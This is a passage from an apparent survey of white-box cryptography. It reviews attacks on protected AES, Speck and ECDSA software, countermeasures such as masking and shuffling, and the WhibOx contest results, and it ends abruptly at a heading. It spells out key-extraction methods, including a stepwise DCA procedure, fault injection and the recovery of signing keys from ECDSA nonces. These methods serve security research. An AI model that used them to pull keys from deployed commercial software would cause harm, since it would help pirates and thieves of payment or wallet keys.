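**The implicit designs.** In 2022, Adrián Ranea, Joachim Vandersmissen and Bart Preneel tried white-box designs for a different kind of cipher, the ARX ciphers, which are built from addition, rotation and XOR. Preneel had co-written several of the attacks on earlier designs. Their example was Speck, a small cipher from the US National Security Agency. An implicit program stores equations that hold only when an input x and an output y belong together, rather than a rule that turns x into y. Once x is known, the equations are linear in y and the program solves them. This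 allows quadratic encodings, which multiply pairs of input bits and are harder to remove than affine ones.

*Cryptanalysis of ARX-based White-box Implementations* (Biryukov, Lambin and Udovenko, 2023) attacks this construction in two settings. If the program's output has no external encoding, the attacker can recover the last round key one bit at a time. Each guess lets the attacker compute one bit of the state before the key was added. If the guess is right, that bit is a quadratic function of the round's input, which the attacker can test for with linear algebra. After recovering the last round key, the attacker repeats the process on the previous round.

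The designers had insisted on external encodings at both ends. For that setting, Biryukov and colleagues separated the addition in a round from the encodings around it, then used several such rounds to recover the key. The running time grows roughly as the sixth power of the word length. They used the designers' code to generate programs for two versions of Speck, with 16-bit and 32-bit words, and tested their key-recovery attacks on these programs.

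They conclude that one ARX round is too simple to serve as a white-box round. They still consider the implicit method an interesting tool, but know of no other type of round that would suit it.

### Attacks on the whole family

The designs may have been broken only because their designers made avoidable mistakes. In 2004, Billet and colleagues saw practical evidence that a strong white-box cipher was hard to build, but no evidence that it was impossible. In his 2013 tutorial, Muir likewise found no flaw in the broken AES and DES designs that every white-box program would have to share. Both statements still hold, but later results go much further for table designs with cancelling encodings.

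*Cryptanalysis of a Generic Class of White-Box Implementations* (Michiels, Gorissen and Hollmann, 2008) covers the class of substitution and linear-transformation ciphers, which repeatedly add a round key, apply public S-boxes and multiply by a public matrix. AES is one, and so is Serpent, the runner-up in the competition that AES won. The attack extracts the round keys from any white-box program that implements such a cipher with the 2002 techniques, if the matrix meets one condition.

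The attack requires each output word to depend on two separate groups of input words, either of which can take it through all its possible values. The attacker can then vary one group while holding the other fixed, as in the BGE attack. Cipher designers favour matrices that spread changes as widely as possible, and these always meet the requirement. The researchers found impractical running times only for unrealistic ciphers, such as ones with linear S-boxes. A designer who chose such a cipher to avoid the attack would have one that is weak even against an ordinary attacker.

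Larger encodings are another possible defense, but they make the program unusable long before they make the attack impractical. Michiels and colleagues estimate that recovering the nonlinear part of an m-bit encoding takes around 2^(3m) steps. The program also needs XOR tables, and a table for two encoded m-bit values has 2^(2m) entries. Forcing the attacker to do about 2^80 steps would require 27-bit encodings, and a single XOR table would then have 2^54 entries, or about 18 million billion.

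Affine encodings can be much wider, because a matrix takes up far less space than a full table. But the general attack by Derbez and colleagues breaks any AES round hidden between two affine encodings, even if these mix all 128 bits. The best earlier general method ignores the structure of the round and would need about 2^149 operations. Derbez and colleagues need about 2^32, because they use the fact that the round contains 16 separate S-boxes. They first work out which combinations of input bits feed each S-box, then solve 16 problems of 8 bits each.

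This attack does not remove nonlinear encodings, so against most designs the attacker must first use something like the first part of the BGE attack. Against the Baek–Cheon–Hong scheme, the general version also does not recover the key. It gives the attacker a working decryption function, which may be all a pirate needs. Similarly, someone stealing a neural network would be content with any readable weights that behaved like the originals.

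Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had published the main algorithm for a different purpose in 2001, the year before the first white-box designs. Derbez and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had clearly pointed out that it solves the critical step in attacking this whole family. In their experience, industry practitioners largely overlooked it too.

These general attacks make it unlikely that another adjustment to the 2002 method would produce a secure AES program. They are much weaker evidence about programs that work differently, and Biryukov and colleagues describe a secure white-box AES as an open problem.

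### What "all broken" covers

The 2019 paper's statement that every published scheme had been broken applies to published designs for standard ciphers, in practice DES and AES. It doesn't cover ciphers designed specially for white-box use, and it barely covers public-key cryptography, in which one key is public and the other secret. Alpirez Bock and colleagues knew of hardly any published white-box methods for the standard public-key algorithms, apart from a 2002 patent.

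This record also excludes private designs. Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues wrote in *On the Ineffectiveness of Internal Encodings* (2018) that all publicly available implementations had proved vulnerable to key extraction, while companies widely deployed commercial ones that they claimed were secure.

The most recent survey is in *WBSLT*, a Tongji University paper by Shi, Gao and colleagues that appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They found 80 papers on white-box defences and 164 on attacks from 2002 to 2025. Eleven of these contained a concrete scheme for a substitution and linear-transformation cipher, and attackers had extracted keys from all eleven. Algebraic attacks like BGE broke some schemes, and automated methods that need little knowledge of the design broke others. *WBSLT* introduces a competing scheme, so the researchers had a reason to stress earlier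 failures, but their count agrees with the 2019 survey.

Their own design, WBSLT, is meant to counter the BGE attack, which requires the attacker to isolate a complete round. In WBSLT, each component leaves part of its computation for the next one to finish, so the boundaries between rounds are harder to find. It also has external encodings and several defences against automated attacks. The optimised AES version needs 9.78 megabytes of tables, about 13 times as much as the 2002 design, and encrypts between 0.18 and 3.29 megabytes a second depending on the device.

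Shi and colleagues say that white-box ciphers of this type have no formal security proof and that confidence in them rests mainly on analysing known attacks. From their own analysis, they conclude that WBSLT resists all the attacks they consider. Karroumi had the same kind of evidence, as did Baek, Cheon and Hong. Shi and colleagues have put their code online, which makes outside testing easier. But their paper is less than a year old, and most of the designs in the table took two to four years to break, so it would mean little if WBSLT remained unbroken after its first year.

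### The need to know the design

In the 2019 paper, Alpirez Bock and colleagues write that before mounting any of these attacks, an attacker must know what type of encodings the program uses and which tables carry out which operations of the cipher. If the design is private, the attacker has to recover both by hand from the machine code.

The attacker does not need to know the random encodings in advance, since the attack finds them. Michiels and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which round and which position in the state each value belongs to, but they explain that watching the program run reveals the round and that the possible positions are usually few enough to try. The attack by Biryukov and colleagues only requires running individual rounds on chosen inputs, whatever code is inside them. The amount of manual work may also be shrinking. *Automating the BGE Attack on White-Box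 Implementations of AES with External Encodings* (Amadori, Michiels and Roelse, 2020) addresses automating the original attack.

Vendors know this literature well. Tancrède Lepoint and Matthieu Rivain were at CryptoExperts when they published their attack, and their co-author Peter Roelse was at Irdeto, another company that sells white-box software. A serious product is therefore unlikely to be a plain copy of the 2002 tables, so the work factors in the table above can't be used as estimates for commercial software.

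An attacker has to do most of the reverse engineering only once for each design. The BGE attack works for every key and every random choice of encodings, so someone who has understood one program from a generator can reuse most of that knowledge on the next. A vendor therefore gains little against such an attacker by sending out new tables from the same generator every month, and has to change the design instead.

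## Automated attacks that need no knowledge of the design

The attacks on the table designs all begin with reverse engineering, and vendors relied on the difficulty of that work. In 2015 and 2016, researchers adapted two smart-card attacks to extract keys from white-box programs with little or no reverse engineering. In differential computation analysis (DCA), the attacker records how the program uses memory and looks for statistical signs of the key. In differential fault analysis (DFA), the attacker corrupts the computation and compares the wrong outputs with the right one.

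### How DCA works

Bos, Hubain and colleagues introduced the first of these attacks in *Differential Computation Analysis* (2016). The 2019 paper by Alpirez Bock and colleagues is a longer version, with more experiments and an explanation of why the attack works. DCA is the power analysis of smart cards with memory accesses in place of electricity. The attacker must be able to run the program between a few dozen and a few thousand times, and must know either the plain inputs or the plain outputs. Against an AES program that accepts ordinary data, the steps are as follows:

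1. Run the program once under an instrumentation tool, which inserts extra instructions into running software, and log every memory access. A plot of the log usually shows the cipher's rounds as a repeating pattern. Ten repeats suggest AES-128, and sixteen suggest DES.
2. Run the program on many random inputs and record one kind of detail each time, such as the lowest byte of every address it reads. Write each record as a string of bits, called a trace. A given position in every trace then corresponds to the same moment in the computation.
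3. Guess one byte k of the first round key. For each input, calculate one bit of S(p ⊕ k), where p is the matching input byte.
4. Sort the traces into two groups according to whether the calculated bit is 0 or 1.
5. Average each group position by position, and subtract one set of averages from the other.
6. Repeat this for the other seven bits of S(p ⊕ k) and for the other 255 guesses. Keep the guess that produces the largest difference at any position.

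To recover all 16 key bytes, the attacker sorts the same traces 16 × 256 × 8 = 32,768 times, which is quick on a PC. The attacker doesn't need to know where the tables are or how the designer encoded them.

Suppose the program stores the predicted bit somewhere in plain form. If the key guess is right, that position is always 0 in one group and always 1 in the other, so the averages differ by 1. A wrong guess gives averages that are close together, as in power analysis. Alpirez Bock and colleagues show both cases for an AES program from a puzzle at the Hack.lu 2009 security conference. With 100 traces, the right guess gave a difference of exactly 1 at four positions, while a wrong guess gave no difference above 0.3. With about 50 traces in each group, chance often produces differences of 0.1, and the largest of several hundred differences will be around 0.3.

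A software trace contains every bit separately and without noise, while power measurements of a smart card combine the effects of many bits and add electrical noise. The researchers compare tracing software to opening the chip and placing a needle on each wire that carries data to memory. Common software defences don't help much. The instrumentation tools cope well with scrambled code and debugger checks, and if a program adds random delays, the attacker can also log its instructions and use them to realign the traces.

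### Results on public programs

Alpirez Bock and colleagues extracted the keys from four public programs with DCA:

| Program | Cipher | Internal encodings | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyseur challenge, 2007 | DES | Yes | 65 |
| Hack.lu challenge, 2009 | AES | No | 16 |
| SSTIC challenge, 2012 | DES | No | 16 |
| Karroumi's design, programmed in 2013 | AES | Yes | About 500 |

Brecht Wyseur based his challenge on the published DES designs, with some improvements. James Muir and a person using the name SysK independently published solutions five years later. DCA solved it in less than an hour, including the time to download the program. This comparison probably exaggerates DCA's advantage, since there may have been nobody working on the challenge for most of those five years. But DCA required no understanding of the design, whereas SysK's solution used a mathematical attack on it.

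The Hack.lu and SSTIC programs had no internal encodings, so an attack could find the plain values. The low number of traces needed to break these programs is weak evidence of how many better-protected software would require.

The program for Karroumi's design was a harder test. With 2,000 traces, the researchers recovered 15 of the 16 key bytes by predicting the S-box output, and they found the last by trying all 256 values. They then predicted a different value, which AES computes partway through the S-box step, and recovered all 16 bytes with about 500 traces. Recording those traces took around 200 seconds on a laptop, and running both versions of the analysis took less than 30 seconds. The number of traces needed varies with the random encodings, but the two versions together always gave the full key.

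A fifth program, from the 2013 NoSuchCon conference, resisted DCA. It used external encodings on its input and output and left out the code that applied and removed them. An attacker therefore did not know the true input to AES and could not predict its intermediate values. Contestants solved the puzzle without finding the key, by turning the encryption program into a decryption program. Members of the DCA team later recovered both the key and the encodings with an algebraic attack. That attack first required laborious work to untangle the code, and earlier contestants had already done much of that work.

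External encodings do not always stop DCA. The researchers also attacked a version of the Karroumi program with external encodings and got similar results, because DCA needs only the unencoded inputs or the unencoded outputs, and they knew the inputs.

DCA also needs a value that depends only on a known input and a small part of the secret. In AES, that part can be a single byte, which takes at most 256 guesses. In the first layer of a neural network, the product of one input and one 16-bit weight would qualify, with up to 65,536 guesses. A complete output of the layer would not qualify, because it may combine thousands of weights.

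### Why random encodings still leak

DCA predicts a plain value, but a program with internal encodings stores only encoded ones. To find out why the prediction still matches, Alpirez Bock and colleagues studied the first-round table for S(p ⊕ k). If the program takes ordinary inputs, this table has no input encoding. The 2002 design's argument for local security assumes an unknown input encoding, so it does not apply here, and only the output encoding protects the key byte.

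Let y be the 8-bit output of the S-box. A linear encoding stores m = A·y, where A is a reversible 8-by-8 matrix of bits. Each bit of m is the XOR of the bits of y that one row of A selects. If a row selects only one bit, m contains that bit unchanged, and DCA gives a peak of 1. Roughly one in five random matrices has such a row. If every row selects at least two bits, the difference for the right key is exactly 0 and the basic attack fails. But the attacker can predict the XOR for each of the 255 possible selections of bits from y, some of which must match the rows of A.

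The 4-bit encodings leak for a different reason. Suppose the attacker predicts one bit of the plain half-byte. This bit is 0 for eight of the 16 possible values and 1 for the other eight. Any one bit of the encoded half-byte is also 1 for exactly eight values. If a of those eight come from the first group, then 8 − a come from the second, and the difference between the group averages is

|a − (8 − a)| / 8 = |a − 4| / 4

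The difference can therefore only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and it is 0 only if a is 4. A random encoding gives a value of 4 about 38% of the time for one pair of plain and encoded bits. To hide the key byte completely, a would have to be 4 for all 32 such pairs in the table.

The researchers built 10,000 tables with random 4-bit encodings and attacked each one. The right key gave a peak of 0.5 for 7,107 tables and a higher peak for another 2,859. DCA failed on only three tables. In those, the right key's peak was 0.25, and at least one wrong key had an equal or slightly higher peak.

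In the Karroumi results, when a predicted bit did not reveal the key, the right guess often ranked last out of 256 instead of somewhere in the middle. This is probably because the encoded bits can balance exactly for the right key, while wrong keys produce small random differences. An unusually flat result is therefore also a clue, and the researchers suggest using it when no guess has a clear peak.

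The 2002 design applies a matrix and then 4-bit encodings. DCA succeeded against a public program of this kind with 2,000 traces, and the right guess for one key byte gave seven peaks of almost 0.5. For programs in which the matrix hides each individual bit, researchers propose a generalised attack that predicts combinations of bits instead. Because any of a table's 32 output bits may leak, trying 34 of the 255 combinations is enough to find a key byte with 99% probability, which makes the attack about four times slower than ordinary DCA.

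The exact cause of the leak is still disputed. According to Tang, Gong and colleagues, later work by Lee and co-workers attributes it to imbalance in the linear encodings and rejects the explanation based on how many bits each row selects. The disagreement doesn't affect the experimental results.

Encodings that act on whole bytes would remove the weakness that comes from splitting a byte in half. Using them everywhere would make the tables too large, so Alpirez Bock and colleagues suggest using them only in the first and last rounds. Even this may not be enough. *Analysis and Improvement of Differential Computation Attacks against Internally-Encoded White-Box Implementations* (Rivain and Wang, 2019) presents stronger versions of DCA that broke a public AES program with byte encodings after ordinary DCA had failed.

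### Injecting faults

In differential fault analysis (DFA), the attacker runs the program repeatedly on the same input, changes a value near the end of each run, and compares the faulty outputs with the correct one. Faulting a smart card takes equipment such as a laser or a device that disturbs the power supply, and the card may destroy itself if it detects the attack. In software, the attacker can flip a bit with a debugger. The first fault attack on white-box DES dates from 2002, and Eloi Sanfelix, Cristofaro Mune and Job de Haas presented practical fault attacks on white-box programs at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2015.

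For AES, the attacker changes one byte of the state just before the last column mixing, which is in the ninth round. Suppose the old and new values of the byte differ by e, meaning that their XOR is e. If it is the first byte in its column, the mixing multiplies e by 2, 1, 1 and 3, so the four bytes of the column enter the tenth round with differences of 2e, e, e and 3e. The tenth round has no column mixing to spread the error further, and exactly four bytes of the output are wrong. Let O and O′ be the correct and faulty values of one of these bytes, and k the matching byte of the last round key. Working backwards through the tenth round gives the difference at its start:

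S⁻¹(O ⊕ k) ⊕ S⁻¹(O′ ⊕ k)

The attacker searches for four key bytes that produce the pattern 2e, e, e, 3e for some value of e. One fault leaves a few hundred possibilities for the four bytes, and a second usually leaves one. Two faults in each of the four columns therefore reveal the last round key, from which the attacker can compute the original AES key. Philippe Teuwen, one of the inventors of DCA, likewise says in his slides that the attack needs eight good faults and a few seconds of analysis.

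The attacker can inject faults at random moments and keep only the outputs in which four bytes are wrong in the expected positions, without first finding the ninth round. Faults that come too early corrupt the whole output, and later ones corrupt too little of it. Alpirez Bock and colleagues recovered the keys of the Wyseur (40 faults), Hack.lu (90), SSTIC (60) and Karroumi (80) programs this way. Internal encodings made no difference because they act on one byte or less at a time, so changing one encoded byte still changes exactly one byte of the AES state.

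Differential fault analysis needs output without an external encoding, so it failed on the NoSuchCon program, which encoded its output. Such an encoding protects a program only while it stays secret, and a film player normally has to undo it on the customer's machine.

### Masking and the attacks on it

White-box designers responded to DCA with defences from the smart-card industry. The main one is masking, in which the program splits each sensitive bit x into n shares:

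x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

The program chooses all but one of the shares at random and sets the last one so that all n shares XOR to x. It then computes on the shares without ever combining them. Any n − 1 shares reveal nothing about x, so no single position in a trace matches the attacker's prediction.

In higher-order DCA, the attacker XORs the recorded bits in groups of n and tests each group. A stretch of 10,000 recorded bits contains about 1.7 × 10^11 groups of three to test, and more shares mean many more groups. On a smart card, where measurements are noisy, masked computations become exponentially harder to attack as the number of shares grows.

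Software traces have no noise, which allows a much more efficient attack called linear decoding analysis. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020), in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*, explain how it works. Suppose the attacker has recorded w bits, v₁ to v_w, and the n shares are somewhere among them. Then there are fixed coefficients a₁ to a_w, each either 0 or 1, such that

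a₁v₁ ⊕ a₂v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ a_w·v_w = x

in every run. The attacker guesses a key byte, predicts x for slightly more than w runs, and tries to solve the resulting linear equations for the coefficients. The right guess gives equations that have a solution, and a wrong guess almost never does. The work for each guess grows as about w^2.8. The number of shares doesn't affect it, so a designer who adds shares makes the program slower without making this attack harder.

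In 2018, Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko proposed non-linear masking to stop linear decoding. Its simplest form represents a bit x by three bits a, b and c such that x = ab ⊕ c, where a and b are random. No XOR of recorded bits always equals x, so the attack's equations have no solution. But ab is 0 in three cases out of four, so c equals x that often, and ordinary DCA can detect this. Biryukov and Udovenko therefore recommended combining linear and non-linear masking.

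An attacker can handle the product ab by adding the product of every pair of recorded bits to the linear equations. This raises the work for each guess from about w^2.8 to about w^5.6. Goubin and colleagues expect w to be between 10^4 and 10^6 for a typical program with some obfuscation. Even at the low end, that is about 2.5 × 10^22 operations per guess.

They also found a shortcut. To multiply two values under linear masking, a program must multiply every share of one value by every share of the other. An attacker who lists everything the program multiplies by a particular bit may therefore have all the shares of a value in one short list. XORing the list removes the linear masking, and DCA can exploit what remains. They used this method to break the three strongest entries in a 2019 public contest, but they first had to clean up the code and map how values flowed through it, so this attack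 takes more human work than ordinary DCA.

*A White-Box Masking Scheme Resisting Computational and Algebraic Attacks* (Seker, Eisenbarth and Liśkiewicz, 2021) merged the two kinds of masking. It represented a bit by XORing several linear shares with the product of several others, and the designer could choose how many of each to use. In 2024, Alex Charlès and Udovenko published an attack that works efficiently for any choice, which they also describe in *Haystack ciphers* (2025). The attacker picks one recorded bit and keeps only the runs in which it is 0. If that bit is one of the multiplied shares, the product is 0 in all those runs, which leaves only linear masking that linear decoding can break. The attacker doesn't know which bits are the multiplied shares but can try every recorded bit in turn.

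### Shuffling and the source of randomness

With shuffling, the program carries out t versions of a step, one with the real data and the rest with dummy data, and changes the position of the real one from run to run. Goubin and colleagues calculate that this reduces the correlation that DCA measures by a factor of t, so the attacker needs t² times as many traces, or 65,536 times as many with 256 versions. An attacker who can locate the versions can add their values together and then needs only 256 times as many.

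Biryukov and Udovenko developed a form of this defence in *Dummy Shuffling against Algebraic Attacks in White-box Implementations*. Charlès and Udovenko explain that, with s copies of the computation, an algebraic attack must consider products of s recorded bits, which soon becomes impractical as s grows. Ordinary DCA still works against dummy shuffling alone, so designers have to combine the shuffling with linear masking. Biryukov and Udovenko conjectured that the combination would resist the best automated trace attacks then known.

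Masking and shuffling need new random numbers in every run. A smart card can get them from a generator built into its chip. A white-box program has to get them from a computer that the attacker controls, and Bos and Michiels point out that the attacker can disable the source. If every random number becomes 0, all but one of the shares of x are 0 and the remaining share is x, so DCA works as it would without masking.

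Designers therefore make the program calculate its own random-looking numbers from the input. But the same input always produces the same numbers, and the attacker has the code that calculates them. Charlès and Udovenko describe generating these numbers securely as a challenging open problem.

Fault injection makes the problem worse, because the attacker can repeat a run exactly except for one flipped bit. If the bit is one of the shares in a linear masking scheme, flipping it changes the hidden value and normally the output. If the bit belongs to an unrelated random number, the output stays the same, and the attacker can ignore that position. One test per bit is enough for linear masking, while dummy shuffling with t copies takes about t, because a bit affects the output only when its copy is the real one. The attacker can also use the same test to find out which copy was real in a given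 run.

Alpirez Bock and colleagues do not think that smart-card defences can simply be moved to software, because the attacker can disable or alter the source of randomness. They recommend tamper-resistant hardware for secrets that need medium-term or long-term protection.

### Redundancy against faults

Hardware often protects against faults by doing a calculation twice and withholding the output if the results differ. A white-box attacker can see both results and copy the faulty one over the correct one, so the comparison finds no difference. Alpirez Bock and colleagues suggest that the program could instead carry extra data that corrects errors as it runs, or use encodings that spread a fault over more of the cipher's state so that the standard DFA equations no longer apply.

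Charlès and Udovenko found ways to attack error correction in the white-box setting. Suppose a program can repair up to f wrong bits in a stored value. The attacker flips bits one at a time, leaving each one flipped, until the output changes, and then undoes the last flip. The program is now already repairing f bits, so it cannot correct another fault.

Other schemes detect errors by checking linear relations between stored bits. The simplest does a calculation twice and checks that the two copies are equal. An attacker can find these relations by applying linear algebra to recorded traces, much as in the attack on linear masking, and then change several bits together so that every relation still holds.

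The researchers conclude that designers have no viable defence against automated fault attacks in the white-box setting. They also say that research on faults has fallen behind research on traces, so defences may be lacking partly because few people have tried to design them.

### Haystack ciphers

Designers tested each new defence against known attacks, but they had no precise definition of resistance to automated attacks in general. Charlès and Udovenko propose one by treating a defence as an encryption scheme, which they call a haystack cipher. The cipher encrypts a bit by splitting it into shares, adding r unrelated random bits and putting all of these in a secret order. That order is the key, and it stays the same for every encryption. The resulting ciphertext represents part of a program trace, where the shares are hidden among many irrelevant values.

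In one standard test of an encryption scheme, the attacker can ask for encryptions of any messages. They then choose two messages, receive an encryption of one, and have to tell which it was. A scheme passes if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing. For a haystack cipher, this test corresponds to attacks that use traces. A harder test also lets the attacker alter encrypted messages and see what they decrypt to, which corresponds to injecting faults.

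Linear masking fails the easier test. With n shares and r random bits, the attacker needs slightly more than n + r encryptions of known bits. The attacker then solves linear equations to find the positions of the shares, as in linear decoding analysis.

A defence that passed both tests could still fail in practice. The model covers how a program stores values but not the calculations it performs on them, which can also leak. It also excludes attackers who study the program's structure, as in the BGE attack or the shortcut that Goubin and colleagues found. Charlès and Udovenko therefore present the model as a minimum requirement. They say it applies to any software that keeps no state between runs, not only to ciphers. A neural network that processes each input separately would fit that description.

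In April 2026, Charlès and Udovenko revised the paper to add a proof about a construction called ISWoDS, which appears to be linear masking on top of dummy shuffling. The abstract still calls secure haystack ciphers a requirement that is "not currently clearly achieved but is plausibly feasible with available tools".

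## Evidence from public contests

Most published attacks target published designs, while vendors keep theirs private. The WhibOx contests, held alongside the annual cryptographic hardware conference CHES, are the main public test of undisclosed designs. According to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), the organisers wanted to expose secret designs to skilled attackers. In four editions since 2017, designers have posted programs containing hidden keys, and anyone could try to extract the keys. Designers may stay anonymous and don't have to explain how their programs work.

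### Rules and results

Each entry in the 2017 contest was a C program that performed AES-128 encryption and whose source code anyone could download. ECRYPT-CSA (2017), the research consortium that organised this first edition, limited entries to 50 MB of source code, 20 MB for the compiled program, 20 MB of working memory and one second per run. An unbroken program earned one point on its first day, two on its second and so on, for a total of n(n+1)/2 after n days. Whoever extracted the key earned as many points as the program had at that moment. From 2019, smaller and faster programs earned points more quickly.

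| Edition | Hidden key | Entries | Outcome | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | All broken before the close | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 24 broken before the close, three afterwards | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | All broken | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | All broken | Nearly 5 days |

Only 13 of the entries in the 2017 contest remained unbroken for more than a day. Participants recovered keys 877 times, an average of about nine per entry, and four participants each broke more than 80 entries. Only one team broke each of the two strongest programs.

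Accounts of the 2019 edition seem to conflict. The WhibOx (2019) results slides list three programs as still unbroken. Goubin and colleagues say all three were broken a few days or weeks after the contest closed. In *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*, Alpírez Bock and Treff give survival times of 51, 50 and 30 days.

These accounts agree if the survival times start when each program was posted. Submissions ended on 1 August and the contest closed on 21 August. The designers posted one program three days before the submission deadline and the other two just before it, so all three were between 20 and 24 days old at the close. A program that lasted 30 days would have been broken about a week after the close, and one that lasted 51 days about a month after. The 2017 winner would also have been unbroken at the close if its designers had posted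 it that late in the contest.

### How attackers broke the 2017 winner

Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, who later developed non-linear masking and dummy shuffling, wrote the program that won in 2017. Four researchers associated with CryptoExperts, the company that wrote the contest's server software, broke it after 28 days. *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, 2018) describes the attack.

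**Removing the obfuscation.** The source code was about 28 MB and had around 1,200 functions with meaningless names. Many were unused or duplicates, and only 20 remained after the researchers cleaned up the code. These 20 functions were the instruction set of a virtual machine, a made-up processor that the program simulated. The encryption was in 15.3 MB of instructions for this machine, so reading the C code revealed little about it. The researchers simulated the machine and wrote out the operations it performed.

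**Extracting a circuit.** The result was a long list of simple operations on bits. The program ran 4,096 AES computations side by side. Three were real and identical, and the rest used fake keys. The researchers followed one real computation to obtain a Boolean circuit of about 600,000 gates, each of which takes one or two bits as input.

They shrank the circuit by running it many times and looking for gates it did not need. If a gate always gave the same output, they replaced it with a constant, and if two gates always agreed, they kept only one. They also flipped the outputs of individual gates. If a flip did not change the final result, the gate was probably there only to supply random-looking numbers, so they removed it. After several rounds, about 280,000 gates remained.

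To find the key, the researchers then mapped which gates fed into which. The first 5% of the circuit contained distinct clusters, and they guessed that each one computed an S-box in the first round of AES. One cluster had 34 output bits. They assumed that each bit of the true S-box output was the XOR of some of these, and they looked for the right combination with linear decoding analysis, the same method that defeats linear masking. For each guess of the key byte, 50 runs gave 50 equations in 35 unknowns (one for each of the 34 bits, plus a constant). Only the right guess gave any solutions, and it gave one for each of the eight output bits. With that many equations, the chance that any wrong guess would fit a given bit was below 1%.

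The analysis was quick because the team applied it to 34 values at a time instead of the whole circuit. They recovered 14 key bytes this way and found the rest by trying every possibility, which was faster than further algebra (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, *How to reveal the secrets of an obscure white-box implementation*, journal version, 2020).

The winning program withstood the standard automated attacks, but one capable team broke it after spending enough time on it. Most of the work went into understanding the code, and the final algebra was simple.

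### The 2019 survivors

Biryukov and Udovenko also wrote the three programs that were still unbroken when the 2019 contest ended. These combined linear and non-linear masking with virtual machines and other obfuscation. Two had source files of nearly 50 MB, much of it useless text that looked like C code and disappeared when the program was compiled.

The other program ran 256 copies of the same circuit, and Goubin and colleagues inferred that only one used the real key. The position of the real copy depended on the input. They found a gate where flipping the bit in just one copy changed the final output, which identified the real copy for a given input. They then recovered 15 of the 16 key bytes from only 767 traces and found the last by exhaustive search. They also confirmed that an attack was possible without locating the real copy, using 15,000 traces.

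The two larger programs produced signals that pointed to many wrong keys in the first round. The researchers attacked the last round instead, where they thought decoy keys were unlikely because the calculation has to match the true output. This gave them the full key of each program.

### What the other 2017 entries contained

Few designers have published anything about their 2017 entries. Alexander Treff attacked the entries to find out how strong they were. Alpírez Bock and Treff report that 37 of the 94 were AES with no white-box protection. Automated DCA broke those and 13 others that used obfuscated code or tables like those of the 2002 design. Attackers had broken all 50 within minutes during the contest.

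DCA broke five more entries after small changes, for example to handle dummy operations that misaligned the traces. The researchers then tried injecting faults. Their DFA tool broke 14 entries automatically, though some took about an hour, and seven more after manual work such as removing duplicate calculations. A second-order version of DCA, which combines pairs of recorded values, broke one masked program.

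Fully automated DCA and DFA together broke 64 entries, or about two-thirds. These results don't show which attack is stronger, because the researchers used DFA only where DCA had failed. The second-order attack took about 16 hours on a program that a contest participant had broken in 78 minutes. A program's resistance to standard tools can therefore be a poor guide to how long it will withstand a skilled attacker.

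*Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) did not break the remaining 17 entries, or 16 without one it counts as invalid. Contestants had broken them all, and at least three had lasted less than a day.

Brent Carmer, Tancrède Lepoint, Alex Malozemoff and Mariana Raykova based one of the stronger entries on a different approach, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a theoretical method for scrambling whole programs with a formal security guarantee. In its results slides, ECRYPT-CSA described the entry as "iO with degraded parameters", meaning that the designers had weakened the settings that security depends on, presumably to meet the contest's limits. The entry lasted eight days and came fifth. This is weak evidence about the full method, but it suggests that in 2017 nobody could fit a secure version into 20 MB and one second.

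### White-box signatures

In 2021 the contest switched to ECDSA, a widely used method for signing messages. Payment apps and cryptocurrency wallets need to protect signing keys on devices that may lack secure storage. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) notes that industry wanted white-box versions but that hardly any research on them existed.

ECDSA uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together, and a fixed public point G. The private key is a large number d. To sign a message, the program first reduces it to a 256-bit number e, called a digest. It then picks a secret number k, called a nonce, and adds G to itself k times. The horizontal coordinate of the resulting point gives r, and the program calculates

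s = (e + r·d) / k

where all arithmetic is modulo a large public prime. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who learns the nonce for one signature can calculate d = (k·s − e) / r. If the program uses the same nonce for two different digests, the two signatures are enough to reveal k and therefore d.

A secure signing program therefore needs an unpredictable nonce for every message. A white-box attacker can disable any outside source of randomness, so the 2021 rules required programs to derive the nonce from the digest. The attacker can then sign the same digest twice with the same nonce and corrupt the second run while it is calculating r. If the faulty signature is (r′, s′), then

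(r − r′) / (s − s′) = k / d

An attacker can calculate d from this ratio and the correct signature. The fault can occur almost anywhere in the long calculation of r, and the program outputs the faulty value the attacker needs. Lookup tables are also poorly suited to ECDSA, because it works with 256-bit numbers, while the AES S-box takes one byte.

All 97 entries fell within 35 hours of posting. A team from IDEMIA, a French company that makes payment and identity technology, broke 92 of them during the contest, mostly with automated attacks. Barbu and colleagues, who include members of that team, later measured how many entries each method could break. They also gave results without 30 weak entries that handled the key or nonce in plain form:

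| Attack | All 97 entries | 67 stronger entries |
|---|---|---|
| Logging calls to a standard arithmetic library | 32% | 1% |
| Finding repeated nonces | 60% | 49% |
| Exploiting patterns in the nonces | 72% | 61% |
| Injecting faults | 75% | 69% |

*Black-box attacks on white-box ECDSA* (2022) describes how researchers at Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, broke 84 contest entries with a generic tool that needed no knowledge of the designs. They did not use differential computation analysis (DCA), because recording a whole run could produce many gigabytes of data per trace.

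The two longest-lasting programs came from a team based mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium. The team adapted the implicit method, which stores equations instead of tables. The lighter program won on points and lasted 33 hours. It blocked the fault attacks by checking each signature before releasing it. However, it passed a multiple of the nonce to the arithmetic library in readable form. Reading that value during two signatures gave the attacker two equations in two unknowns, one of which was the key.

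The heavier program fixed this weakness and lasted 35 hours. It resisted all the IDEMIA team's automated attacks, but its designers say that anyone who reverse-engineers it can easily break it. Even the best program of 2021 therefore depended on keeping its design secret.

### How far to trust the survival times

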